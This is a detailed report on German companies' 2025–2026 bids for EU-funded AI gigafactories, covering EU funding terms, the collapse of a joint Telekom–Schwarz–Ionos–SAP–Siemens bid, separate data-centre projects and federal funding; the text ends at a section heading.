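# German bids for EU AI gigafactories: Deutsche Telekom, the Schwarz Group and their rivals

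## What the EU offered in 2025 and which German firms were interested

"AI gigafactory" is the European Union's term for a very large data centre for developing and running artificial intelligence (AI) models, which private companies would build and operate with some public money. The EU plans about 100,000 AI chips for each site. These processors, usually graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, do the calculations behind a model. In spring 2025 the German companies Deutsche Telekom, the Schwarz Group, Ionos, SAP and Siemens discussed bidding for a site together. The joint bid failed, and several of the five continued with their own plans. The formal competition did not open until 30 July 2026, and by early December 2026 no German bidder had won an award.

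### AI factories and AI gigafactories

The EU already had a smaller programme, called AI factories. An AI factory is a publicly funded supercomputer with data stores, training courses, and staff who help start-ups and researchers use the machine. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU, or EuroHPC) runs that programme and also became responsible for organising the gigafactory competition. It is a legal body through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. By April 2025 it had chosen 13 AI factories.

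One of them is at Jülich in North Rhine-Westphalia, centred on the supercomputer Jupiter, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, according to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025). *Europe's AI Booster* (2025), by the research organisation Helmholtz, reports that the AI factory has about 55 million euros in funding from EuroHPC, the federal research ministry and two state governments, and is meant mainly for start-ups and smaller firms.

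Jupiter is close to the top of the range for an AI factory. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) set the upper end of that range at 25,000 advanced processors and the size of a gigafactory at more than 100,000, so gigafactories are usually described as four times as large. The gap in computing power would probably be wider, because the Commission wanted the latest generation of processors in the gigafactories, and newer processors do more work than older ones.

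The planners were less exact about what this capacity was for. In April the Commission wrote of models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training. Six weeks later EuroHPC JU wrote of tens of trillions in *AI Gigafactories* (2025), a set of draft slides for its governing board. Both intended the sites for the largest and most complex models and expected the sites to connect with the existing AI factories.

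The two types differ in ownership at least as much as in size. EuroHPC owns Jupiter and paid half its cost, and the German federal government and North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest. Private investors would pay most of the cost of a gigafactory, and its operator would sell computing time at market prices. In August 2025 the German government said in a reply to members of parliament that a gigafactory was at its core a commercial offering and needed operators and investors (Deutscher Bundestag, *Zum möglichen Aufbau einer KI-Gigafabrik in Deutschland*, 2025). Any firm considering a bid therefore had to ask whether it could find enough paying customers.

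### The EU's reasons

In the action plan, the Commission said Europe needed gigafactories to compete globally in the most advanced models and to keep its "strategic autonomy" in science and critical industries. In a separate passage on data centres in general, it said the EU lagged behind the United States and China in capacity and relied heavily on cloud infrastructure controlled by other parts of the world. It warned that "excessive dependence on non-EU infrastructure may bring economic security risks".

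The Commission named no American company, but the trade outlet TelecomTV, in *DT eyes 'leading role' in EU's AI Gigafactory project*, described the aim as less reliance on the large US "hyperscalers". These are the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run cloud computing on the largest scale.

Members of the Bundestag asked the German government how far a gigafactory could reduce that reliance. The government replied that gigafactories could add to the supply of AI computing for European customers who wanted more trustworthiness and security than competitors offered, but that complete independence from technology suppliers outside the EU was probably not a sensible goal. Because the chips usually come from Nvidia, an American company, "sovereign" in this debate mostly means that a European company operates the machines on European soil.

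heise online reported in April 2025, in *EU Commission*, that the Commission also promised the sites would serve all users on fair terms, and saw this as a major difference from the large projects in the United States and China.

### The money on offer

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the programme at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. It was part of InvestAI, an initiative to raise 200 billion euros for AI in Europe, including 20 billion for gigafactories. The European Commission initially mentioned four sites in *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), but by April it was mentioning up to five.

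The 20 billion euros were probably the total investment planned, including private money. In April the Commission said it wanted to "mobilise" 20 billion in investment, and heise online noted at the time that nobody could tell how much of it would come from EU funds. TelecomTV, however, described the full 20 billion as Commission funding. The EU expected one site to cost 3 to 5 billion euros, so five would cost 15 to 25 billion, and 20 billion would cover about the full cost. A public share of 35 percent, the highest under discussion, would come to between 5.25 and 8.75 billion euros for all five.

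The EU had no new budget for its share, so the first money was to come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe, which funds research, and Digital Europe. Member states could add some of their EU regional development money. Loans from the European Investment Bank, the EU's own lender, and equity from its investment fund would supplement the grants, with guarantees to reduce the risk for private investors. Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, the German IT industry association, called the 20 billion necessary but insufficient, given what other countries were spending.

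The clearest account of the public funding is in the EuroHPC slides of 22 May 2025. The EU and the host country would together give grants of up to 35 percent of the capital cost of the computing equipment. Industry and investors would provide at least 65 percent of that cost and pay all the running costs. This is consistent with the German government's statement in August that investors would have to cover about two thirds.

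Industry expected a higher bill than the EU did. heise online, in *Billion-euro project for AI gigafactory of German tech companies failed for now*, set the EU's 3 to 5 billion euros against an industry estimate of at least 6 billion. It gave no breakdown of either, so the difference may lie in chip prices or simply in what each side counted. If the public share covered a full 35 percent of the total, investors would face these sums:

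| Cost of one site | Public money at 35 percent | Left for private investors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion euros (EU, low) | 1.05 billion | 1.95 billion |
| 5 billion euros (EU, high) | 1.75 billion | 3.25 billion |
| 6 billion euros (industry, minimum) | 2.10 billion | 3.90 billion |

The private share doubles from the top row of the table to the bottom one. The table also makes the offer look more generous than it was, because the 35 percent applied only to computing equipment. In later answers to questions about the programme, EuroHPC JU counted chips, memory, storage, networking, racks and their cooling as eligible, and excluded the building and the site's general utilities. If 4 of the 6 billion euros went on eligible equipment, the grant would be at most 1.4 billion, and investors would need 4.6 billion, not including running costs such as electricity.

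In return, the draft terms would give public bodies, start-ups and smaller firms computing time in proportion to the public investment in the equipment. If that meant an equal percentage, an operator with the full grant would have 65 percent of its capacity left to sell, and those sales would have to cover its share of the equipment, the entire building and all the running costs. The slides mention an alternative in which the public side would buy guaranteed computing time at market prices instead of giving a grant. EuroHPC adopted that idea in the changed terms of 2026. The number of sites also rose that year to as many as seven, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026).

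The KI Bundesverband, which represents German AI companies, welcomed the plan in its position paper *KI Gigafactories* of 22 May 2025. But it asked for better-designed funding and for "anchor customers" from the public sector, meaning large buyers whose orders would keep a site in business. Christian Temath of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS told heise online that a gigafactory would need suitable services at competitive prices. He proposed starting with fewer than 100,000 chips to limit the initial outlay, since the equipment would otherwise be out of date within a few years. This matters to investors because a chip that stands idle for its first two years loses much of its value without earning anything.

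### The expression of interest

On 9 April 2025, the Commission and EuroHPC opened a call for expressions of interest in AI gigafactories, a step before any formal competition. Firms could not apply for the funding itself in the first half of the year. Respondents had until 17:00 on 20 June to outline a project, including its partners, budget, location, computing performance, technical specifications and sustainability plans, along with a feasibility analysis.

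An expression of interest did not oblige the company to build a gigafactory or the EU to pay for one. The form of the funding was also open. Lawyers writing for EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, noted that the call stated only that funding "may" take the form of a public-private partnership.

EuroHPC planned to screen the proposals and then meet each consortium individually, joined by the Commission, the European Investment Bank and the member states concerned. Only promising, viable projects would go forward. The formal call was to follow in the last quarter of 2025 but was delayed by more than half a year.

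Under the draft conditions for that call, a member state or a company headquartered in the EU would have to lead the bid, and the country hosting the site would have to back it. In Germany that backing looked easy to get, because the new government of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had promised in its coalition agreement to bring at least one gigafactory to the country.

The response was far larger than the Commission had expected. The European Commission reported in *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025) that it had received 76 submissions, for 60 sites in 16 member states. Together the respondents expected to buy at least three million GPUs, enough for 30 gigafactories of the planned size, while the EU planned to support at most five. The Commission kept the names confidential, but respondents could identify themselves.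 Kroet (2025) reported in *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says* that the "vast majority" of the responses came from Europe.

These totals are better evidence of interest than of capacity that will be built. Three million chips across 60 sites is an average of 50,000 per site, half the size in the EU's definition. The one German submission with public figures would start near that average. In *EU funding*, heise online reported that Ionos and the construction company Hochtief proposed to start with just over 50,000 GPUs and leave room for more than 100,000.

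The funding figure is even less precise. The members of the Bundestag who questioned the government cited press reports of up to 230 billion euros in private capital. Spread over three million chips, that is about 77,000 euros a chip, or 7.7 billion euros for a site with 100,000 chips. Both totals are imprecise, so the result is only a rough indication, but it is closer to the industry's estimate than to the EU's.

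### The five German firms

*Media report*, Knobloch's late May 2025 article for heise online, named the five companies in the German talks. Three of them, Deutsche Telekom, the Schwarz Group and Ionos, sell cloud computing and could have run a gigafactory themselves. SAP and Siemens looked more like suppliers and customers.

Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, provides IT services to businesses and public bodies through its division T-Systems. Christine Knackfuss-Nikolic, the chief technology officer of T-Systems, told TelecomTV that the company was ready to take a leading role and to invest, and pointed to more than 20 years of experience. She described the chance to build independent infrastructure as "now or never". A gigafactory would have let Telekom offer large-scale AI computing to customers who hesitate to use an American cloud.

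The Schwarz Group, an unlisted company, owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. Its IT division, Schwarz Digits, runs the cloud service STACKIT. The group was planning a data centre at Lübbenau in Brandenburg and considered the site suitable for a gigafactory. EU support would have helped equip the site and put the retailer's cloud business in a much stronger position to win outside customers.

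Ionos, based in Montabaur, hosts websites and sells cloud services. It has some 30 years in the business and experience running large computing loads, but it is far smaller than Telekom or Schwarz and needed partners with money. Its chief executive, Achim Weiß, called the EU initiative an important step towards digital sovereignty, which is also Ionos's selling point against its American competitors.

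SAP makes software that large companies use to run their accounts, purchasing and personnel. It could have contributed applications and many corporate customers, and gained European computing capacity for the AI functions in its own products. In May, board member Thomas Saueressig said that such a project was possible only in partnership. By the June deadline, cloudmagazin (2025) reported, SAP was staying out of the process because it saw itself mainly as a software provider and had little need for its own AI factory.

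Siemens, the engineering group, was the least visible of the five. In *German consortium in talks to build AI data centre, Handelsblatt reports* (2025), Reuters left it out of its list of companies in the talks. Siemens makes automation systems and electrical equipment, so it could plausibly have supplied part of the data centre's power and building technology. It could also have bought computing time to train models for factories and machines.

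## The attempt at one German bid and its failure, May to June 2025

The talks became public in the last week of May 2025. TelecomTV reported that managers had spoken about them at a technology conference that the business newspaper Handelsblatt held in Heilbronn. On 27 May, a little over three weeks before the deadline, Handelsblatt reported that the companies were negotiating a joint application. One person familiar with the talks told the newspaper that the participants wanted to meet that week to settle on a concept, and Knobloch noted that the location and financing were still open.

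Siemens' part in the talks is unclear, since Reuters did not list the company and Siemens is not known to have commented publicly on its role.

Accounts differ on how firm the alliance was. cloudmagazin (2025) described a consortium that the companies had unveiled in Heilbronn, but the managers were more careful. Thomas Saueressig of SAP said the partners were still discussing which model was right, and Rolf Schumann, the head of Schwarz's digital division, only hoped that "we can bring everyone together". It is therefore more accurate to say that negotiations failed than that a consortium broke apart.

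### The case for a joint bid

SAP cited the project's economics as a reason for working together, while Telekom cited urgency and Ionos cited digital sovereignty. Schumann wanted to bring in more companies.

The cost explains much of the interest in a joint bid. With the full public share of the funding, five equal partners would each have paid 780 million euros towards a 6-billion-euro site. If only the three cloud providers had invested, each would have paid 1.3 billion.

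There was also a political argument for a single bid. With so few sites on offer, two German winners looked unlikely, and rival German bids would mostly have competed with each other. Andreas Weiss, managing director of the internet industry association eco, told reporters that several expressions of interest were no problem at first glance, but that it would be "nonsensical" if Germany ended up submitting competing applications.

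But regional groups were forming before the five-company talks became known. The KI Bundesverband's *Die AI Gigafactories* (2025), the position paper of 22 May, called for companies to work together across state and national borders because the sites were so large. It also backed an emerging consortium in Baden-Württemberg, around the Heilbronn AI park IPAI and the research network Cyber Valley, as well as initiatives in North Rhine-Westphalia.

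### The collapse

On Thursday 19 June, one day before the deadline, the newspaper Tagesspiegel reported that Telekom, Ionos and Schwarz's IT subsidiary would apply separately because they could not agree on a common concept. Reuters asked the companies for comment, and Reuters' *German firms to submit separate EU bids for AI data centre* contains most of what they said on the record:

- SAP was "not seeking a role as an operator or investor" in gigafactories. It was examining what it could contribute as a supplier of technology and software.
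- Ionos called its submission an initial expression of interest and said it would make an official application later in the year with "partners".
- Schwarz declined to say whether it was bidding separately. If a German consortium did form, it said, everyone would have to help build the "fastest, most reliable and most convincing" gigafactory.
- Telekom was not available. A spokesperson later confirmed that it would submit an expression of interest, according to cloudmagazin, and invited other companies and institutions to join.

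None of these statements explained why the talks had failed. The explanations come almost entirely from people whom the press did not name.

### The reported causes

Handelsblatt published the fullest account, based on information from the companies and industry circles, and heise online summarised it on the day of the deadline. According to these sources, Telekom and the Schwarz Group both claimed leadership of the joint bid, and the corporate cultures of a listed telecommunications company and an owner-managed retailer did not fit together.

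Public statements support the leadership claim in Telekom's case, since Christine Knackfuss-Nikolic of T-Systems had openly said that the company was ready to lead. Schumann had spoken only of bringing everyone together. The point about culture is harder to check, because the insiders gave no example of a decision it affected. A listed company has to justify a risky investment of this size to its shareholders, while an unlisted one can wait longer for a return, which may be what the insiders meant.

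The companies also disagreed about where to build. Schwarz proposed its Lübbenau site in Brandenburg. Insiders told Handelsblatt that the premiers of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia had each proposed their own state. The arguments over site and leadership were probably connected, because at Lübbenau the other companies would have joined a project that Schwarz had started on its own terms.

Many in the industry considered Bavaria a poor choice because of its high industrial power prices and grid bottlenecks. In an answer to Florian von Brunn, a Social Democratic member of the state parliament, the state government rejected the criticism of the grid, writing that Bavaria had connection points with enough capacity for a gigafactory (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 24.06.2025*, 2025). It did not mention electricity prices.

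Von Brunn had also asked what the government had done in recent months to bring about a joint German solution. The government named no step towards a joint bid in its reply. It said it was in close contact with the Commission, the federal government, researchers and companies, so that the initiative would reflect Bavaria's strengths as a location.

The federal government did not try to settle the matter either. In its August reply to the Bundestag, it said it had not steered the companies' decisions on whether to take part, and that doing so would not have been appropriate for a commercial project. It said the states could support individual proposals but left the choice of site to the operators, so nobody in government had the task of choosing between Brandenburg, Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia.

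SAP's reluctance is the best documented of the possible causes, because the company stated its position publicly. Without SAP as an investor, the remaining companies had to find more money. But SAP made its statement when the talks were already failing, so its reluctance may have been as much a result of the failure as a cause. There is less evidence about Siemens. Handelsblatt reported that it was in the talks, and the press reported no bid from it in June.

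Heise online suggested, without citing anyone, that Telekom's separate agreement with Nvidia for a German data centre with at least 10,000 chips may also have contributed to the rift. Telekom presented the project as running in parallel with its EU bid, and Himmer (2025) wrote for T-Systems, in *Feeding a GPU-hungry Europe*, that the project was meant to become part of the later gigafactories. Even so, the agreement gave Telekom a way to start without the other four.

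### The separate expressions of interest

What is known of the German submissions comes from the applicants and the press, and some of it emerged only months after the deadline.

| Applicant | Site | Planned size | Partners named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom | None published in June | None published in June | None published in June |
| Schwarz Digits | Lübbenau, Brandenburg | Up to 100,000 chips, 200 megawatts | High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart |
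| Ionos and Hochtief | None published | Over 50,000 chips, expandable to over 100,000 | No others by name |
| Blue Swan (Bavaria) | Schweinfurt, public by autumn 2025 | 223 megawatts in the first phase (2026 plan) | Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, Investa |

Telekom disclosed the least. Later in 2025 its chief executive, Tim Höttges, told investors that North Rhine-Westphalia was under consideration and that Telekom had talked to the energy company RWE about sites that already had electricity and water approvals. RCR Wireless' *Deutsche Telekom targets 2026 start for AI ‘Gigafactory’* named Nvidia and the investment firm Brookfield as partners, but it does not clearly separate the gigafactory from the smaller Nvidia project, so it is unclear which project they were partners in.

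The heise online article *76 interested parties want to build AI gigafactories in the EU* reported Schwarz's partnership with the Stuttgart computing centre. The figures for the site come from a weaker source, Bluefield Research's short market summary *Schwarz AI Gigafactory Pushes German Sovereignty, Tests Water Limits* (2025). It describes a 13-hectare site that Schwarz proposed to the federal government on 11 July, three weeks after the EU deadline, so the EU submission may have differed. The power and chip figures are at least consistent with each other, as they work out at 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and everything else on the site.

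Ionos disclosed more about its bid than the other companies did. IONOS (2025) announced on 20 June that it had submitted its expression of interest with Hochtief, a construction group from Essen that has built data centres totalling about 6 gigawatts. Hochtief had the experience in building and financing on this scale that Ionos lacked. The two companies planned to start operating as early as 2027, a year before the EU expected its first gigafactories to open. They intended to pay for the project with equity, partnership models, loans and EU funding, but did not give a total amount. They said that technology and security firms and research institutes supported the bid, but did not name any.

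Hochtief's owner since the 2010s, the Spanish construction group ACS, also had an interest in a rival bid. It belonged to the Spanish consortium led by Telefónica, according to BeBeez's *Cities across Europe line up to host EU’s AI ‘gigafactories’* (2025).

Press reports said Bavaria was supporting the Ionos bid. The Bavarian government denied this, telling von Brunn that its own expression of interest, Blue Swan, was unconnected to any Ionos initiative. The denial is the better evidence because it is an official answer to parliament and the press reports relied on unnamed sources.

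Blue Swan differed from the company bids because a state government initiated it and a public research institution, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, coordinated it. The partners said they wanted not only to rent out computing time but also to develop AI models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, and train them for industrial uses. heise online's *Bavaria and Vienna apply as locations for EU-funded AI gigafactories* named the property developer Investa as a member of the consortium. Bavaria's science minister, Markus Blume, said that many future users had already signed letters of intent, though such letters usually don't oblige the signatories to buy anything.

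By autumn, Bavaria had settled on the Schweinfurt area. In the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 08.10.2025* (2025), the state government cited the area's stable power supply near the former Grafenrheinfeld nuclear plant and a new north-south power line due in 2028, but said it could not yet give reliable figures for cost or size. *The Blue Swan AI Gigafactory* (Kranzlmüller, 2026) gave firmer plans for a 48-hectare former US military site with room for 32 data centre modules. The first phase would have six modules and draw 223 megawatts. At Lübbenau's 2 kilowatts per chip, that would power about 110,000 chips.

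The public list of German applicants is probably incomplete. No site, size or partners are public for a possible bid by Impossible Cloud, a smaller German cloud company. Silicon Saxony, the microelectronics industry association for the Dresden area, offered its support to "a strong and powerful German consortium" and demanded that the gigafactories use European semiconductors.

### Doubts about the business

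The split left each bidder with a larger share of a risk that many in the industry already thought too high. The KI Bundesverband pointed out that, under the draft terms, the operator would have to pay for electricity, maintenance and staff even for computing time it gave to public users free of charge. The association called this close to a zero-sum game, in which the grant was little more than advance payment for public use. It proposed that the state pay for each hour it used and that operators receive tax relief, for example on electricity.

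IONOS wrote in its *Bewertung*, a later paper on the draft EU rules, that in the medium term operating a gigafactory would clearly cost more than building it. A grant tied to the purchase of equipment would not cover those larger operating costs.

Demand was just as uncertain. The KI Bundesverband warned that an operator would have to win customers from established cloud providers and would first have to give them reasons to switch, such as a better price or better data protection.

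Christian Temath proposed a smaller start in response to this uncertainty. As a rough example of the possible savings, suppose that 100,000 chips and the equipment around them cost 4 billion euros and lose their value evenly over five years. If half of them stood idle for the first two years, the operator would lose 800 million euros in value. Buying that half later would avoid the loss and provide newer chips.

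However, a smaller site cannot train the largest models as quickly, and the EU set up the programme mainly for those models. Ionos and Hochtief's plan came closest to Temath's idea of the published German plans, with about half the chips at the start.

### The option of merging later

The companies lost little by applying separately in June, because nothing they submitted was binding. The German applicants could still join forces during the selection, according to the Tagesspiegel report on the collapse, which Murray (2025) relayed in *German firms to submit competing EU bids for AI data centre*. Bastian Koller, managing director of the Stuttgart computing centre, also expected consortia to form as the process went on. His centre was supporting Schwarz but already worked with the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, the coordinator of the rival Blue Swan, in an AI factory called HammerHAI.

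The Commission also had reason to want fewer bids, as it had expected only six or seven. According to heise online's *Selection process for AI gigafactories*, it discussed with member states whether to bundle applications by country, and Poland was already considering a joint project with the Baltic states. In Germany, the large companies had not settled who would lead, as each had so far claimed that role.

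## Separate data centres, renewed talks and government backing, mid-2025 to mid-2026

In the second half of 2025, before the EU had opened its competition, Telekom and Schwarz both went ahead with AI data centres that needed no EU money. By November they had resumed talks on a joint gigafactory.

### The Industrial AI Cloud in Munich

Telekom announced its project with Nvidia in June 2025, the month the joint bid collapsed. In *AI Turbo for Gigafactories*, Langkamp described a 10,000-chip cloud service for European manufacturers, due to open in 2026 at the latest. Nvidia would supply the chips, the servers and software for tasks such as simulating a factory. Telekom would provide and run the data centre, sell the computing time and handle security.

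The two companies presented the details of the service, by then called the Industrial AI Cloud, in November 2025. In *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*, Schindera put the partnership at one billion euros and the equipment at up to 10,000 chips from Blackwell, then Nvidia's current generation. Telekom and its partner Polarise saved time by renovating an existing data centre in Munich. Höttges said they were turning an idea into computing power in six months, but the opening in February 2026 came about eight months after the June announcement.

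SAP and Siemens, which had held back from the gigafactory, both took part in the smaller project. SAP supplies its software platform and applications, which it and Telekom want to offer to public bodies and security agencies as a "Deutschland-Stack". Siemens is a customer. Its chief executive, Roland Busch, said in a statement published by Deutsche Telekom that Siemens would use the computing power itself and also sell software that runs on it, so that carmakers such as Mercedes-Benz and BMW could run complex simulations. SAP and Siemens had seemed likely to play much the same roles in a gigafactory, but the smaller project didn't require them to share the risk of building one.

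Other early users included the Munich robotics company Agile Robots, whose robots also helped install the servers, and the American AI search company Perplexity, which wanted to answer German users' queries on machines in Germany. Bernhard, in *Ausverkauft*, later added Daimler Truck and the developers of the German language model Soofi. By November 2026 Telekom had sold all the capacity of the first stage, which was a tenth the size of a gigafactory, and was expanding the site. Ferri Abolhassan, the head of T-Systems, said customers mostly wanted the Blackwell chips and that a second class of card was harder to sell.

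Telekom said the site would increase Germany's AI computing power by around 50 percent, but Schindera gave no baseline. The site's stated performance of 0.5 exaflops, or half a billion billion calculations per second, is about half that of the Jupiter supercomputer in Jülich, so Telekom may have compared it with Jupiter alone.

The Munich site is not an EU gigafactory. Schindera said Telekom was building it independently of the EU project and called it a "speedboat" for companies that wanted to use AI immediately. The German government and the press still sometimes called it a gigafactory. Telekom had encouraged the confusion in June by putting the word in its headline and promising that the project would "pave the way" for the EU site. In November it called the site an "AI factory". That fits its size, but it is not an AI factory in the EU's sense either, because EuroHPC neither selected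 nor funds it.

### Schwarz's data centre at Lübbenau

Schwarz's project is ten times as large. According to heise online's *Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Group*, the group plans to spend 11 billion euros at Lübbenau and install up to 100,000 AI chips. It wants to process its own data there, including orders, payments and the loyalty programmes of Lidl and Kaufland, and to sell storage and computing power to other companies.

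Unlike Ionos, for example, Schwarz has a customer from the first day in its own retail business. But a supermarket group is unlikely to need 100,000 AI chips for its own logistics and loyalty cards. In November 2026, INDUSTRIEMAGAZIN's *Lidl gegen die Tech-Giganten* described Lübbenau as an 11-billion-euro bet and argued that the group's cloud needed outside customers.

Lübbenau is also the site Schwarz proposed for a gigafactory in 2025, but it would become an EU gigafactory only if a bid that included it won the tender. Germany is taking part in the larger class, for which Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* gave a minimum of 100,000 advanced processors, at least 40,000 of them in the first phase. Lübbenau would meet that minimum only when fully equipped. The first stage in Munich had a quarter of the chips required for the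 first phase.

The two private projects are also a useful check on the EU's cost estimate:

| Project | AI chips | Stated cost | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial AI Cloud, first stage | Up to 10,000 | About 1 billion euros | About 100,000 euros |
| Lübbenau | Up to 100,000 | 11 billion euros | About 110,000 euros |
| Gigafactory, EU estimate of 2025 | About 100,000 | 3 to 5 billion euros | 30,000 to 50,000 euros |
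| Gigafactory, industry estimate of 2025 | About 100,000 | At least 6 billion euros | At least 60,000 euros |

At the prices in the first two rows, a site with 100,000 chips would cost 10 to 11 billion euros, at least twice the EU's estimate. The comparison is rough, because Telekom's 1 billion euros may include software and services, and Schwarz's 11 billion may include ordinary cloud servers and several years of expansion. Still, both companies were spending their own money, and they arrived at similar figures.

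Schwarz has since announced plans for another large data centre, at Dummerstorf in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. Hesse (2026), in *Deutschland bekommt ein neues KI-Rechenzentrum für 5,6 Milliarden Euro*, reported in August that the group wants to invest about 5.6 billion euros there by 2033, if it gets the permits. The planned capacity is 240 megawatts, with a possible later expansion to 1 gigawatt. The investment works out at about 23 million euros per megawatt, compared with 55 million at Lübbenau if that site's reported capacity of 200 megawatts is correct. The Lübbenau figure is most likely higher because it includes far more AI chips, the most expensive part of such a site.

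### Telekom and Schwarz resume talks

The first public sign of a new alliance came in mid-November 2025, at a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin. Rolf Schumann, by then co-chief executive of Schwarz Digits, said his company had teamed up with Telekom "to bring the Gigafactory to Germany". McNevin noted on 2 December, in *Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Group contemplating a joint “AI gigafactory”?*, that Höttges was standing nearby on the stage.

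Handelsblatt then reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the two companies were negotiating a joint bid. The talks were well advanced, but three of the six said a formal agreement was still pending. Höttges and Gerd Chrzanowski, the chief executive of the Schwarz Group, had personally started the talks. In June, insiders had blamed the failure partly on a dispute between the companies over leadership, which the two chief executives were best placed to settle.

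According to the same report, the Canadian investment firm Brookfield could help finance the project. Brookfield had already been linked to Telekom's plans earlier in 2025, so it may have entered the talks through Telekom. The reports did not say how much Brookfield might provide, or whether it would own part of the site or lend money to it. An outside investor would have been valuable because the bidders would have needed to raise billions of euros even with the maximum public share.

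A Telekom spokeswoman told Handelsblatt that the group was interested in building the EU gigafactory "in a leading position" for Germany, but would not comment on a joint bid. Schwarz and Brookfield declined to comment. Schumann's remark in Berlin is therefore the only on-the-record statement from that period that Telekom and Schwarz were working together. It is good evidence that they intended to bid jointly, since he ran the division that would have built the site. It does not show that they had agreed on a location, how to divide the costs or who would lead.

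### Federal support and the money behind it

Research minister Dorothee Bär repeated the coalition's promise of at least one German gigafactory in her budget speech of 10 July 2025 (Bundesregierung, 2025). A month later, the government had still not set a sum for it.

The opposition party AfD had asked whether the government would provide funding, how much, from which ministry's budget, and whether this would include tax relief. In its reply, Bundestag printed paper 21/1179, the government answered these questions together in two sentences, saying that the EU was still negotiating the financial conditions and that the government was exploring how it could contribute. It had held confidential talks with every company that approached it and was pressing for suitable terms in Brussels. It considered the German expressions of interest "substantial" and took them as a sign that companies were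 willing to invest, which was optimistic because none of the applicants had committed any money.

In November both responsible ministers spoke at the presentation of the Industrial AI Cloud. Karsten Wildberger, the minister for digital affairs, welcomed the investment by Telekom and Nvidia and promised a draft data centre strategy by the end of the year, with better conditions for building and running them. He also had high hopes for the gigafactory, and said Germany and Europe should help shape AI and not be "spectators". Bär said there was demand for AI computing power. She praised the project as a private initiative, so her support involved no public funding.

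The first known federal sum dates from the following winter, when the government wrote to the Bundestag's budget committee that it wanted to put 805 million euros into a gigafactory, according to a Bundestag paper from early 2026. The money was to come from the special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, which the government finances by borrowing outside the regular budget.

The same paper cites a Handelsblatt report about a six-hour workshop at Wildberger's ministry on 14 January 2026, to which the government had invited senior federal and state officials and industry representatives. One aim was an internal commitment to direct federal and state computing needs to a German gigafactory. Such a commitment could be worth as much to an operator as a grant, because it would provide the public anchor customer that the KI Bundesverband had asked for. The aim also went further than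 the government's hands-off reply of August 2025. No figure for this demand is public, and an internal commitment would not give an operator a contract to show its lenders.

By July 2026, Germany and 17 other member states had signed a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC that lets them and EuroHPC buy computing time from the gigafactories together. Germany is one of five countries participating in the larger class, with Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and that class is limited to three projects. A German site is therefore likely but not certain. *Bundesregierung pocht auf Zuschlag für KI-Superrechenzentren* (2026) reported that the federal government publicly insisted on an award for Germany on the day the tender opened.

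A week later the research ministry said it had raised federal funding by about 200 million euros to one billion, according to *Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf* (2026). This is the largest and most specific promise of German public money so far. By comparison, when the tender opened, France promised to order computing capacity worth 100 million euros and said it would look for further investment with other European countries. But the German funding depends on a German bid winning, and no company had received any of it by early December 2026.

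### Support from the states

The German states offered sites and political support. Bavaria went furthest, with its own bid, Blue Swan. Each state could back its own favourite, so their support could strengthen several competing German bids.

No state is known to have committed a specific sum to a gigafactory. Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, praised Telekom's Munich data centre in November 2026 as an exemplary investment made without state money, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reported. The states may help most as customers, if they send their own computing work to a German site.

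### Doubts about the financing and the end of the alliance

The bidders were losing confidence in the EU's contribution while the German government was working on its own. By 2 April 2026, the specialist news service Tagesspiegel Background had reported on internal EU documents that capped the EU's contribution at 4 billion euros for all five planned sites. Member states and private companies would have to provide the rest of the planned 20 billion euros.

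Ionos chief Achim Weiß said that if there were only 4 billion euros for five gigafactories, "the project is dead", according to osna.fm's *German IT Leaders Cast Doubt on AI Gigafactory Plans Amid Funding Gap*. Höttges said at a conference in Berlin, "Under these circumstances we will not build them". He added that Germany and Europe needed a gigafactory but Telekom did not. Telekom could take this position because it already had the Munich site and could expand it whenever customers asked for more capacity.

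An equal split of the 4 billion euros would have given each site 800 million. The federal government's 805 million was almost the same, which suggests that it planned to match the EU's contribution. The two contributions together would have covered about 27 percent of a 6-billion-euro site, but only about 15 percent of one that cost as much as Lübbenau. Weiß's objection was therefore stronger if a site's cost would be closer to that of the private projects than to the EU's estimate.

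The EU later improved its offer. Under the tender, a project in the larger class can receive up to 1 billion euros from the EU over two phases, and the increased federal funding again matches that amount, for a total of up to 2 billion euros. That is a third of the industry's minimum estimate. Both executives also had an interest in sounding pessimistic while the terms were still open, so their statements were partly a negotiating position.

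At the time of these remarks, osna.fm still described Telekom as applying jointly with Schwarz. By 30 July 2026 the alliance was apparently over. In a report for BÖRSE ONLINE, the news agency dpa-AFX listed Telekom and Schwarz Digits among the German companies competing with separate bids. The break probably came between the spring and late July, although they may have stopped negotiating earlier without announcing it.

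Neither company is known to have explained why. dpa-AFX gave the reluctance of SAP and Siemens as one reason a joint German bid failed, but it was referring to the 2025 attempt, not the later talks between Telekom and Schwarz. The financing doubts are one possible cause, since Höttges was threatening not to build at all while Schwarz was committed to Lübbenau. The choice of site is another. In November 2026 Höttges said Telekom would most like to build in Bavaria. If he already held that view in the spring, the two companies were divided over location, as the first five had been in June 2025.

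## The 2026 tender and the German bidders' response

The tender that EuroHPC opened on 30 July 2026 differed from the offer the German companies had discussed a year earlier. The public side would now buy computing time from sites that were already running, instead of helping to pay for the equipment in advance. Most of the EU's money depended on a budget that the member states had not yet agreed.

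### Two classes, two phases

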